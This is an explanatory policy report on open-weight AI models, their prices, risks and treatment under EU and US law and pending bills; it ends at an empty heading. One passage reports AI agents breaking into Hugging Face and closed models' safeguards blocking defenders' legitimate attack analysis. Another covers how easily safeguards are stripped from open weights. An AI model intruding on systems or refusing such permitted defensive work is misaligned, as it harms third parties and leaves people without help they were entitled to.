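# Open-weight AI models and the law: prices, interoperability and research access weighed against misuse

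## What an open-weight release is, and why lawmakers are arguing about it

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone can then download, run and change the model. A closed model stays on the computers of its developer or a partner, and outsiders can use it only as a service. Lawmakers in the United States and the European Union are deciding whether the law should protect open-weight releases, require tests before them, or restrict them. The debate intensified in July 2026, when a Chinese company announced an open-weight model that came close to the best American models.

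Weights are the numbers a developer adjusts to train an AI model. The developer runs text, images or other data through a large network of simple calculations and changes the weights a little at a time to improve the outputs. Weights are also called parameters, and a leading model has trillions of them, stored in a set of files. Anyone with these files and powerful enough hardware can run the whole model, but the files don't include the data or code that produced it.

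### Renting a model and holding a copy

Suppose a hospital wants a model to draft discharge letters from doctors' notes. If it rents a closed model, its software sends each set of notes to the supplier's servers, which return a draft. The supplier charges by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word. If the hospital downloads an open-weight model instead, its engineers copy the weights onto machines the hospital controls, and the notes stay within the hospital.

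The renting hospital can inspect only the model's inputs and outputs. For example, it can run a thousand test letters and count the mistakes. The hospital with the weights can also inspect the calculations in between, and can repeat a test next year on exactly the same model. It can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the hospital's own examples, such as letters its doctors have approved. Some suppliers of closed models sell fine-tuning too, on their own servers and within limits they set.

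A supplier may keep patient data for a time after a hospital sends it. Anthropic, one of the leading American developers, required that customer data sent to Fable 5 be kept for 30 days so that it could study and block attempts to get round its safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Suppliers also retire old models, while a downloaded copy has no retirement date. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists 9 November 2027 as the earliest retirement date for Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's current top model for general customers.

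A hospital that rents access to an AI model can lose it suddenly. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic's other models stayed available, so a hospital could have moved its letters to one of them, but it would have had to repeat its checks on the substitute. The order would not have affected a hospital running its own copy of an open-weight model.

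To run its own copy of a model, the hospital must supply the hardware and the safeguards. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, needs at least four of Nvidia's GB300 data-centre processors in its most compressed version and sixteen in its full one, according to Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo*. The French developer Mistral has warned users of its Large 4 model that the safeguards on its own service are not included with the weights, according to the Russian report *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026).

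In a third, intermediate arrangement, the hospital pays a host, a company that runs the model on its own servers and sells access to it. Any number of companies can host the same open-weight model. The hospital needs no special hardware and can switch hosts if one shuts down or raises its price. But it must send its notes to the host, so it loses the privacy of running the model on its own machines.

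### Degrees of openness

Developers offer more arrangements than just closed and open-weight. The table lists four, each with a recent model.

| Degree | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Service only | Answers from the developer's or a partner's servers | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI, November 2026) |
| Supervised access | More than ordinary customers get, after a check on who they are, but no weights | Claude Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic, November 2026) |
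| Weights | The trained model itself, under a licence that may set conditions | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI, November 2026) |
| Weights with data and code | The trained model and the means to study how it came about and rebuild it | Olmo 3 (Allen Institute for AI, November 2025) |

Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. TecAdmin reports that Anthropic offers it mainly to organisations that pass a verification programme in one of those fields. These organisations can ask it for more than the public can, but they still send their requests to Anthropic's service. Olmo 3, at the other end of the table, comes from a non-profit research institute in Seattle and is much smaller than the leading commercial models. Its largest version has 32 billion parameters, about a ninetieth as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

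People in the policy debate often use "open source" and "open weight" interchangeably, as Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) points out. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, objects to this. According to IT-Online, it argues that weights show only the final state of a model, and that without the training code and an account of the data, others cannot reproduce the model, audit how its makers built it or trace a bias to its origin, and can modify it only superficially. The Initiative accepts that weights may be enough for low-stakes uses, but says they are not enough in fields such as healthcare.

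With the weights, the hospital can measure whether the drafts are worse for elderly patients, for example, and fine-tune the model to correct the fault. It cannot find out whether the training data contained few records of such patients, or what other faults remain from the same cause. The objection therefore identifies a real gap in accountability, but a closed model leaves the hospital with the same gap and fewer ways to work around it.

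Licences are another reason to distinguish "open weight" from "open source". Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, lets anyone download and modify Kimi K3, but a business that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use once it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over twelve months. Because the licence discriminates against some businesses, it does not meet the Initiative's definition of open source. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, credits Moonshot for consistently calling the model "open weight".

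### No recall and no monitoring

Two properties of an open-weight release drive the legal dispute, and the first is that nobody can take it back. The June order worked within hours because Fable 5 ran only on servers that Anthropic or its partners controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights, the order would have reached only the company, and copies on other people's machines would have kept working. A developer that finds a dangerous flaw in an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

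Developers must therefore build in any protection before release, and it has to survive tampering. Refusals learned in training are weak protection because users can often remove them easily, as Hedlin (2026) concedes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* while arguing for more American releases. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data is harder to undo. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. By the company's own figures, the published version solved 81% of the problems on a hard security test, against 90.5% for a version without the restriction, so the measure removed only a small part of the skill.

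The other property is that the developer cannot see what people do with the model. The supplier of a closed model receives every request, so it can look for patterns of abuse and close accounts. Anthropic said it suspects that no developer can yet block every attempt to bypass a model's safeguards, so for Fable 5 it tries to make such attempts narrow or expensive and monitors traffic to catch those that succeed. A developer cannot do that monitoring when the model runs on someone else's computer. A company that hosts an open-weight model can watch its own customers, but anyone who wants to avoid scrutiny can run a private copy, limited mainly by hardware. The largest models need data-centre equipment, while some smaller ones run on a personal device.

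Supporters and critics of open release largely rely on the same facts. The hospital values its copy because no supplier or government can withdraw it and no outsider can read the notes. A criminal group would value a copy for the same reasons. No technical setting preserves these benefits for the hospital while denying them to the criminal group, which is why the dispute has moved to legislatures.

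### Kimi K3

The question was less pressing for several years because American officials believed that open-weight models, particularly Chinese ones, trailed the best closed models by a comfortable margin, usually estimated at six to twelve months. In April 2026 the US government's AI testing centre put the newest model from the Chinese company DeepSeek about eight months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July.

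K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which made it the largest open-weight model to date. The largest Chinese models before it, DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Meituan's LongCat-2.0, had 1.6 trillion, according to Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* (2026). K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for any one token, which keeps the running cost down. Moonshot first offered the model as a paid service, then released the weights on 27 July as a 1.56-terabyte download. Willison found seven hosts already selling K3 that day, most at Moonshot's price.

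K3's standing against the closed models depended on the test. The evaluation company Arena ranked it first for building web interfaces, ahead of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Vals AI placed it second overall, behind Fable 5, while Artificial Analysis judged it comparable to the slightly older GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The results in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* are also mixed. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, K3 scored 67.5, against 70.0 for Fable 5 and 73.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming tasks, K3 led with 42, against 35 for Fable 5 and 39 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Fable 5 dropped to a fallback on 35% of those tasks, and Moonshot acknowledges that this may have lowered Fable 5's score.

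Measuring the gap in days gives a steadier picture. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on a common index to when the open model's weights became public. By that count, K3 was 95 days behind, level with the closed models of late April. The American lead had shrunk to about three months, well short of the eight months the government had estimated in the spring but more than some July headlines implied.

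Officials in Washington feared that tougher safety rules might slow American developers while Chinese ones caught up, and that looser rules might allow the release of more dangerous models. A ban on Chinese models would protect American suppliers at home but not abroad. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Trump under Pressure from All Sides over Chinese AI Surge* (2026) reports that the White House accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of copying Anthropic's strongest model through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, and suggested that it had evaded export controls on Nvidia chips. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought it too early to tell whether recent Chinese systems had drawn on his own company's models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

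K3 worried investors because the high valuations of American AI companies rest on the belief that heavy spending on computing power buys a lasting lead. The model was nearly equal to Fable 5 but cost $15 per million output tokens instead of $50. *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (Gordon, 2026) reports that on 17 July the chipmaker TSMC fell 7% despite a 77% rise in quarterly operating profit, and SoftBank, which investors often treat as a stand-in for OpenAI, fell 9%. Chip shares had begun to fall before the launch, so K3 explains only part of the drop. The Chinese developer Z.ai, which also publishes open weights, lost almost 30%, a sign that investors saw K3 as a threat to Moonshot's open rivals too.

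### Who publishes the leading models now

Kimi K3.1 Pro has since taken K3's place. Moonshot began selling it as a service on 23 October and published its weights on 4 November. Raschka found that on 3 December it led all open-weight models with an index score of 337, compared with 368 for Claude Fable 5.2 at the closed frontier. It was 64 days behind the closed frontier when its weights came out and 93 days behind by December.

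Ergo, Amazon's first frontier-class open-weight model, scored 323, which put it ahead of other American open-weight models and 177 days behind the closed models. Amazon (2026) reports that Ergo beats K3.1 Pro by 65.4 to 58.6 on tasks drawn from Amazon's own businesses, but trails it by 74.2 to 77.9 on DeepSWE. The first comparison deserves less weight because Amazon chose the tasks.

These gaps do not form a neat trend. Llama 3.1 405B, from the American company Meta, was only 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, closer than K3 was two years later. The true gaps are probably longer than the public ones, because developers of closed models may reach a given score in private well before they release a model.

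Most of the other strong releases are Chinese. In September Hedlin named Z.ai's GLM 5.3, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 alongside K3. Mistral, the main European contender, has a trillion-parameter model. But a company's nationality does not determine whether it releases its weights. Alibaba sells its newer Qwen4-Max only as a service, while Amazon, whose cloud business also sells access to closed models, has decided to give Ergo away.

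The argument took shape in a few weeks of summer 2026. Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after the June order, and Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July. The next day China's president, Xi Jinping, promised continued support for open release. By 20 July American officials were again discussing measures that would amount to a ban on Chinese models, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). In a letter dated 24 July, 235 companies defended open weights. Anthropic answered with a statement on 27 July, the day the K3 weights appeared, and on 28 July 1,324 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). By 5 August the White House had settled on a voluntary framework for AI developers that excludes open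 models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The argument now has three sides. Many technology companies and startups want the law to protect open release. Anthropic and others want every capable model, open or closed, to be tested before release. Security officials and their allies in Washington want restrictions by country of origin, which in practice means restrictions on Chinese models.

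## What current laws and bills say about open weights

No law in the European Union or the United States forbids publishing a model's weights as such, but the laws differ in how publication affects a developer's other duties. EU law exempts open-source models from some paperwork unless they are very large. California and New York impose the same duties on developers of open and closed models. The FRONTIER Act, the main bill in Congress, would also cover both, and under it, releasing weights could require a new report on the model's risks.

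Most of these measures cover developers based on the number of arithmetic operations, such as multiplications, used to train a model. This count is convenient because a developer knows it before anyone has tested the model, and because more computing has usually produced a more capable model. The EU's main threshold is 10^25 operations. The American measures set theirs ten times higher, at 10^26.

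### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, have applied since 2 August 2025. A developer must keep technical documentation for regulators, give documentation to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the model's training data. Article 53 exempts open-source models from the two documentation duties, but their developers must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the training summary. An open-source developer based outside the EU also does not have to appoint a representative in the EU.

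To qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone access, use, change and redistribute the model. It need not publish the training data, so the Act's idea of open source is looser than the Open Source Initiative's. But the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 rule out licences that limit a model to research or non-commercial use, restrict companies above a certain number of users, or require a separate commercial agreement for particular uses. Kimi K3 probably fails this test, because Moonshot's licence requires larger companies that sell access to models to sign a separate agreement. A developer that charges for the model itself also loses the exemption.

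The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk. The developer of a systemic-risk model must meet all four ordinary duties and also test the model adversarially, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. These duties are the same for open and closed models. According to the Act's preamble, early notice is particularly important for open releases because a developer may find it harder to comply once the weights are out.

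Kimi K3 may well fall between the European threshold of 10^25 training operations and the American one of 10^26. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per token for each parameter in use, and K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token. If Moonshot trained K3 on 30 trillion tokens, about twice as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1, training took about 1.9 × 10^25 operations. Reaching 10^26 would take about 160 trillion tokens. Further training by trial and reward adds to the count, but it would have to add a great deal to reach the American threshold.

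These rules mostly don't apply to a company that only adapts someone else's model. Under the Commission's guidelines, it becomes responsible as a developer only if its changes use more than a third of the computing that went into the original model. A hospital that fine-tunes an open-weight model on discharge letters would use far less than that.

The Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after those rules took effect. It can demand information, evaluate models itself, order a developer to withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission proposed the main package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, in November 2025, chiefly to delay the Act's separate rules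 for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring. The proposal did not change the open-source exemption or the systemic-risk threshold.

### American policy from SB 1047 to the AI Action Plan

California came close to a stricter rule in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Developers would have had to be able to shut these models down, and could not have released one that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage. Open-source developers objected that nobody can shut down copies on other people's machines, and legislators narrowed the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control. The limit on risky releases stayed, and it would have affected open-weight models most, since a developer cannot add protection to them after release.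 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. NTIA judged open releases by their marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions and advised the government to monitor the risks and keep the ability to act if the evidence changed. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control but exempted published weights. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, days before companies had to comply.

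The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 endorsed open models as national policy. It recommended cheaper access to computing for startups and academics, and help for smaller businesses in adopting open models. It left developers to decide whether to publish weights. The plan has no force of law, so it neither protects a release nor binds a later administration.

### The state laws

California returned to the subject with SB 53, in force since January 2026. It keeps the 10^26 line but does not ban risky releases. Every developer above the line must publish a report when it deploys a new model and must tell the state about serious safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Deploying a model includes making it available for modification and copying, so releasing it for download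 counts as well as offering it as a paid service. Open-weight developers get no exemption and no extra duties. The law makes one adjustment for them, which is that large developers must describe their protections against theft only for weights they have not released.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would bring it close to California's law. Like that law, it does not distinguish between open and closed releases. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, reports that Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 shortly before the first federal draft appeared in June 2026. The federal bill's sponsors consider the three state measures closely related.

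The Trump administration has tried to weaken state AI laws without waiting for Congress. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over them, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override some state laws. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to displace state law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Neither the order nor the proposal repeals any of the three laws, so developers must plan on obeying them.

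### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot launched K3. The bill would create the first federal duties for developers of the most capable models. Anyone who uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model would be a "frontier developer". Two further tiers would depend on a company's revenue and AI development spending over the previous three years.

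| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone training a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a risk plan, pay for a yearly outside audit, and register with the Commerce Department |
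| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed verification organisation, which reports at least every six months |

The tiers apply to open and closed developers alike, but the revenue test favours companies that give their models away. A lab that spent $2 billion from investors and had less than $50 million in revenue would stay in the lowest tier, while one that spent the same amount and sold access to its model would probably move up.

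Publishing weights clearly triggers the reporting duty. The bill defines deploying a model as making it available to others "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A lab could therefore give its weights to an outside tester without deploying the model, but posting them for anyone to download would count as deployment.

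Under the bill, a developer that sells access to a model and later publishes its weights might have to report twice. The bill requires a new report for any "substantial modification", which includes releasing a model's weights if the change is significant enough to need a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Moonshot sold access before publishing the weights of both K3 and K3.1 Pro. If both models were above the threshold, the company would have had to consider a second report each time. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have 180 days after the bill became law to write criteria for what counts as a substantial modification.

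Under other provisions, publishing weights would reduce a developer's duties. Large developers must describe how they secure "nonpublic" weights, so that duty ends on publication. But the definition of a critical safety incident is poorly drafted for open models, because it includes any "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights. California's version applies only when the result is death or bodily injury, while the federal version has no such condition. If a developer publishes weights under a licence that forbids removing the safeguards, and someone removes them, the developer could have 72 hours from learning of it to file a report, even though such changes are routine with open models. A licence that permits all changes would avoid the problem, which gives developers an odd incentive to drop safety conditions from their licences.

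It is also unclear whether companies that fine-tune a model count as frontier developers. The 10^26 count includes the original training run and later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". On one reading, a hospital that fine-tuned a very large open-weight model would inherit the whole count and become a frontier developer, and it would have to publish a report if it shared the result. On a more sensible reading, only the computing that the hospital itself used would count. Another House bill, H.R. 8094, avoids this ambiguity by counting only computing "used by the entity". The FRONTIER Act could use the same wording.

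The Under Secretary could raise the threshold by regulation but would need a new law to lower it. This protects small developers from gradually expanding regulation. It also means that a model like K3, if it does fall under 10^26 operations, would stay outside the bill however capable it proved to be.

None of the three tiers bans the release of weights. A verification organisation would judge whether a very large developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as one where the model's expected benefits outweigh the risk. An open-weight developer could count cheaper access and outside research among those benefits. An unfavourable verdict would not stop a release by itself, although the regulations could make some corrections compulsory. The Secretary of Commerce would have the power to stop a model by issuing an emergency order against an "imminent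 catastrophic risk", which would also cover modified copies unless the order provided otherwise. Whether such an order could be enforced against weights already released is a separate question.

### Whether another open model can serve as the baseline

Suppose a lab wants to publish a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, and an existing open-weight model gives the same help. The lab would argue that its release adds no risk. Two phrases in the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk determine whether the Act allows that argument.

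The definition covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with a weapon, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades human control. For weapons, the help must be "assistance that is not publicly available". A separate exception excludes information the public can get in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model".

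The exception does not help the lab, because the existing model is itself a foundation model, which the bill defines as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A textbook or a web page would count as an outside source. So would a scientific program that does only one job, because it is not a foundation model. The wording also leaves a loophole, since the lab could point to a website where someone had posted the existing model's answers.

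The lab has a better argument from the first phrase, which does not mention foundation models. Anyone can download the older model, so its help is publicly available in the ordinary sense. If that is enough, the new model gives no "assistance that is not publicly available", and the lab does not need the exception. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan does not settle the matter, because it describes the exception as covering "publicly accessible information" and leaves out the words about foundation models.

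The lab would probably still lose. The exception concerns information that a model outputs, and of the three kinds of incident, only the weapons kind depends mainly on information. If a downloadable model were enough to make weapons help public, the words "other than a foundation model" would have almost no effect, and courts usually avoid readings that make part of a law pointless. The lab could also argue that its model would not "materially contribute" to an attack that the older model already made possible. It would have to show, on the facts of each case, that an attacker would have managed just as well without its release.

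So the better reading is that another open model cannot serve as the baseline, though the text is vague enough to be disputed in court. California's SB 53 has the same exception but avoids the conflict, because its weapons clause concerns "expert-level assistance" and does not mention public availability. The vetoed SB 1047 excluded information available from sources other than a model *covered by the bill*, so a smaller AI model could have counted as a source. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models allows lighter testing of a model that is at least as safe as a reference model. The reference can be a model that has already passed a full risk assessment, but being downloadable is not enough to qualify.

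If any open model could serve as the baseline, the least careful developer in the world would set the standard, and every later release at the same level would escape scrutiny. If no open model could, an American lab might have to report a catastrophic risk for publishing a model weaker than one already available from Beijing. Congress should settle this in the definition, because the choice affects risk reports, verification and emergency orders.

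### Two bills that favour open models

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, H.R. 10152, would place no duties on developers. The office of Rep. Gabe Evans says in *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026) that the bill would direct the Commerce Department to find and address barriers to using American open models and to work with the startups that make them. The department would also assess leading models from "foreign adversary" countries for risks such as data leaks, censorship and help with weapons. It would publish the results and compare those models with American ones on price, performance and adoption. Only models from US persons would qualify for support.

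The bill would promote American open models and warn about Chinese ones, and The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) also presents it this way. It would not ban Chinese models or shield American developers from the FRONTIER Act or state laws. Its influence would come from the published comparisons, which government buyers and cautious companies might follow.

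H.R. 8094, the U.S. House's *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*, would exempt some open models, those that qualify as a "fully open-source model," from its disclosure rules. The FTC would write these rules for widely used or powerful models. Companies would have to describe their training data, their models' limitations and the models' performance on sensitive subjects such as medicine, weapons and elections. The rules would cover a company whose model meets any of four tests: more than 10 million monthly users, more than 10 million monthly downloads, more than 10^26 training operations, or high performance at tasks that could seriously threaten security, public health or civil rights. The last test could cover an efficient model that the FRONTIER Act would not.

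The bill doesn't define "fully open-source", though LegisLetter's *H.R. 8094* (2026) expects the FTC to address this in its rulemaking. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 would qualify on any reasonable reading because it was released with its data and code. Kimi K3 and Amazon's Ergo probably would not, because "fully" suggests more than weights, and because the download test would cover few models if every downloadable one were exempt. The strict reading makes sense for a disclosure law, since a developer that publishes its data and code has already disclosed most of what the FTC would ask for, while one that publishes only weights has disclosed nothing about its training data.

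The exemption would leave a disclosure gap when companies build on exempt models. A company that builds on another covered company's model can link to the original disclosure page and report only its own changes. If the original model is exempt, there may be no such page, and customers would depend on whatever the open-source project chose to publish.

### Voluntary review and the August decision

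President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that created a voluntary review of the most capable models. Developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before they share a model with other trusted partners, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Developers of both open and closed models can decline to take part without breaking any rule.

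On 4 August White House officials told American AI companies in a private meeting that Chinese open-weight models would be exempt from this testing. *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, cites people familiar with the matter and adds that the framework may never become public. The report describes the exemption as covering open-weight models in general, so American releases such as Ergo appear to be exempt too. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said the same week that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI and that formal regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours.

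Since nobody had to submit a model, the decision relieved no developer of a legal duty. It does treat rivals differently, because the government asks American companies with closed models for early access and asks nothing of Moonshot. Officials can still download an open-weight model and test it on the day it appears. They lose only the chance to examine it before release, when the developer can still fix a fault in every copy.

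In July a senior administration official said there was "plenty of ongoing work" on Chinese open models beyond the June order, according to Semafor. Cairncross said at the time that the order also covers "open-source scanning", though the phrase may refer to checking ordinary open-source software for security holes. Reflection AI, an American startup, had proposed its own framework for open models to the White House.

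### What lapses in January

The 119th Congress ends at noon on 3 January 2027. Any bill that the House and Senate have not both passed by then lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it and start over in committee. The three House bills described above face this deadline, as does the American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, which would replace voluntary review with a compulsory check by the National Security Agency before deployment.

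The FRONTIER Act has been with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and secondarily with the Science Committee, since its introduction (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In September Obernolte, one of its sponsors, still hoped for a hearing in November and a combined AI bill that could reach a floor vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). On 19 November fellow sponsor Trahan published an outline of a revised bill, but the full text had not appeared by the end of the month (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not signed on to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

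The main change concerns state law. The July text would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. The revised version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Under the July text, an open-weight developer would file one set of reports for the whole country, while under the revision California or New York could require more. A state law that banned the publication of certain weights might well survive even the July text, because it would fall outside all three areas.

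H.R. 10152 moved fastest. Evans introduced it on 27 August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th) Congressional Activities* (2026), and a subcommittee approved it five days later. It still needed approval from the full Energy and Commerce Committee and votes in both chambers. H.R. 8094 has been in the same committee since 26 March.

Democrats will control both chambers in January, with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, so Trahan's version is more likely to pass than Obernolte's. But a bill would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects pressure for frontier safety rules but calls their scope and timing uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). The state laws and the executive order do not depend on when Congress acts.

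| Measure | Duties of a developer that publishes weights, compared with a closed one | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, below systemic risk | Fewer, if the licence qualifies as open source | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk (presumed above 10^25 operations) | Same | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Same | In force |
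| New York RAISE Act | Same | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Probably the same | Passed in 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Same tiers; possibly a second report when weights follow a paid service | In committee; lapses 3 January 2027 |
| Open-Source AI Leadership Act (H.R. 10152) | No duties for either; support for American open models | Through subcommittee; lapses 3 January 2027 |
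| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (H.R. 8094) | None if "fully open-source"; otherwise the same | In committee; lapses 3 January 2027 |
| Executive order of June 2026 | No duties for either; open-weight models left out of voluntary testing | In effect |

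## The case for protecting open release in law

On 24 July 2026, while the Trump administration was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, a group of technology companies led by Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta published an open letter defending open weights. The first version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, had 25 signatures. The list grew to more than 270 within two weeks, according to AI Central's *Cui Bono*. Microsoft has since closed the list. The signatories include chipmakers (Nvidia, AMD and Intel), cloud companies (Amazon, Google and Microsoft), investors such as Andreessen Horowitz, and developers of open models such as Meta and Mistral. Anthropic and the leading Chinese developers did not sign.

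The signatories take open-source software as their precedent and want AI to develop in the same way. Since the 1980s, programmers have published code that anyone can study and change, and that code now supports most of the internet.

### The argument in steps

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) contains an eight-step argument. Five of the steps are claims of fact and three are value judgements.

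1. Organisations that could never train an advanced model can build on one with public weights, and need not pay top prices for routine work. (Fact)
2. Open weights increase competition among model developers, cloud companies, chipmakers and application companies, which lowers prices and speeds up innovation. (Fact)
3. Many people should share the gains from AI, not a few companies. (Value)
4. Customers with the weights can control their data, adapt the model and avoid lock-in, the cost of leaving a supplier. (Fact)
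5. Customers ought to have that control, and ought to own what they build with AI. (Value)
6. When many outsiders can examine a model, they find and fix faults that its developer would miss, and defenders get tools to match the attackers'. (Fact)
7. Reliance on a few closed models creates single points of failure, because outsiders cannot see when such a model has a fault. (Fact)
8. These benefits outweigh the danger of a release that nobody can recall. (Value)

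The signatories conclude that Washington should build up open models and avoid "premature restrictions" on them.

The claims about access and control are the easiest to accept, at least for organisations that can run their own copy of a model. Kimi K3's low price is early evidence for the claim about competition. The June order against Fable 5 showed the danger of relying on a few suppliers. Several competing closed models would reduce that danger, but each supplier could still withdraw its model.

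The security claim is the most disputed. Its supporters can point to July 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models. Hugging Face's staff asked closed models to help analyse the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests, according to *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, an October 2026 policy memo from the Manhattan Institute. The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own servers. The incident is good evidence that safeguards can hinder defenders, but it doesn't show whether defenders or attackers gain more from open release overall. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks attackers are at least as likely to gain more.

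The signatories' conclusion depends on a last step that they never state. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of the weights and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they argue that prohibition is the wrong response. That answers people who want a ban, and Amodei wrote on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated one. Someone could accept all five factual claims and still want a test before each release.

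The signatories come closest to answering that position when they call for protections tied to harms that have occurred. This standard works reasonably well for a closed model, which its developer can withdraw, but proof that an open-weight model had caused harm would come after thousands of people had copied the files. Their argument is therefore much stronger against a ban than against testing before release.

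### The signatories' interests

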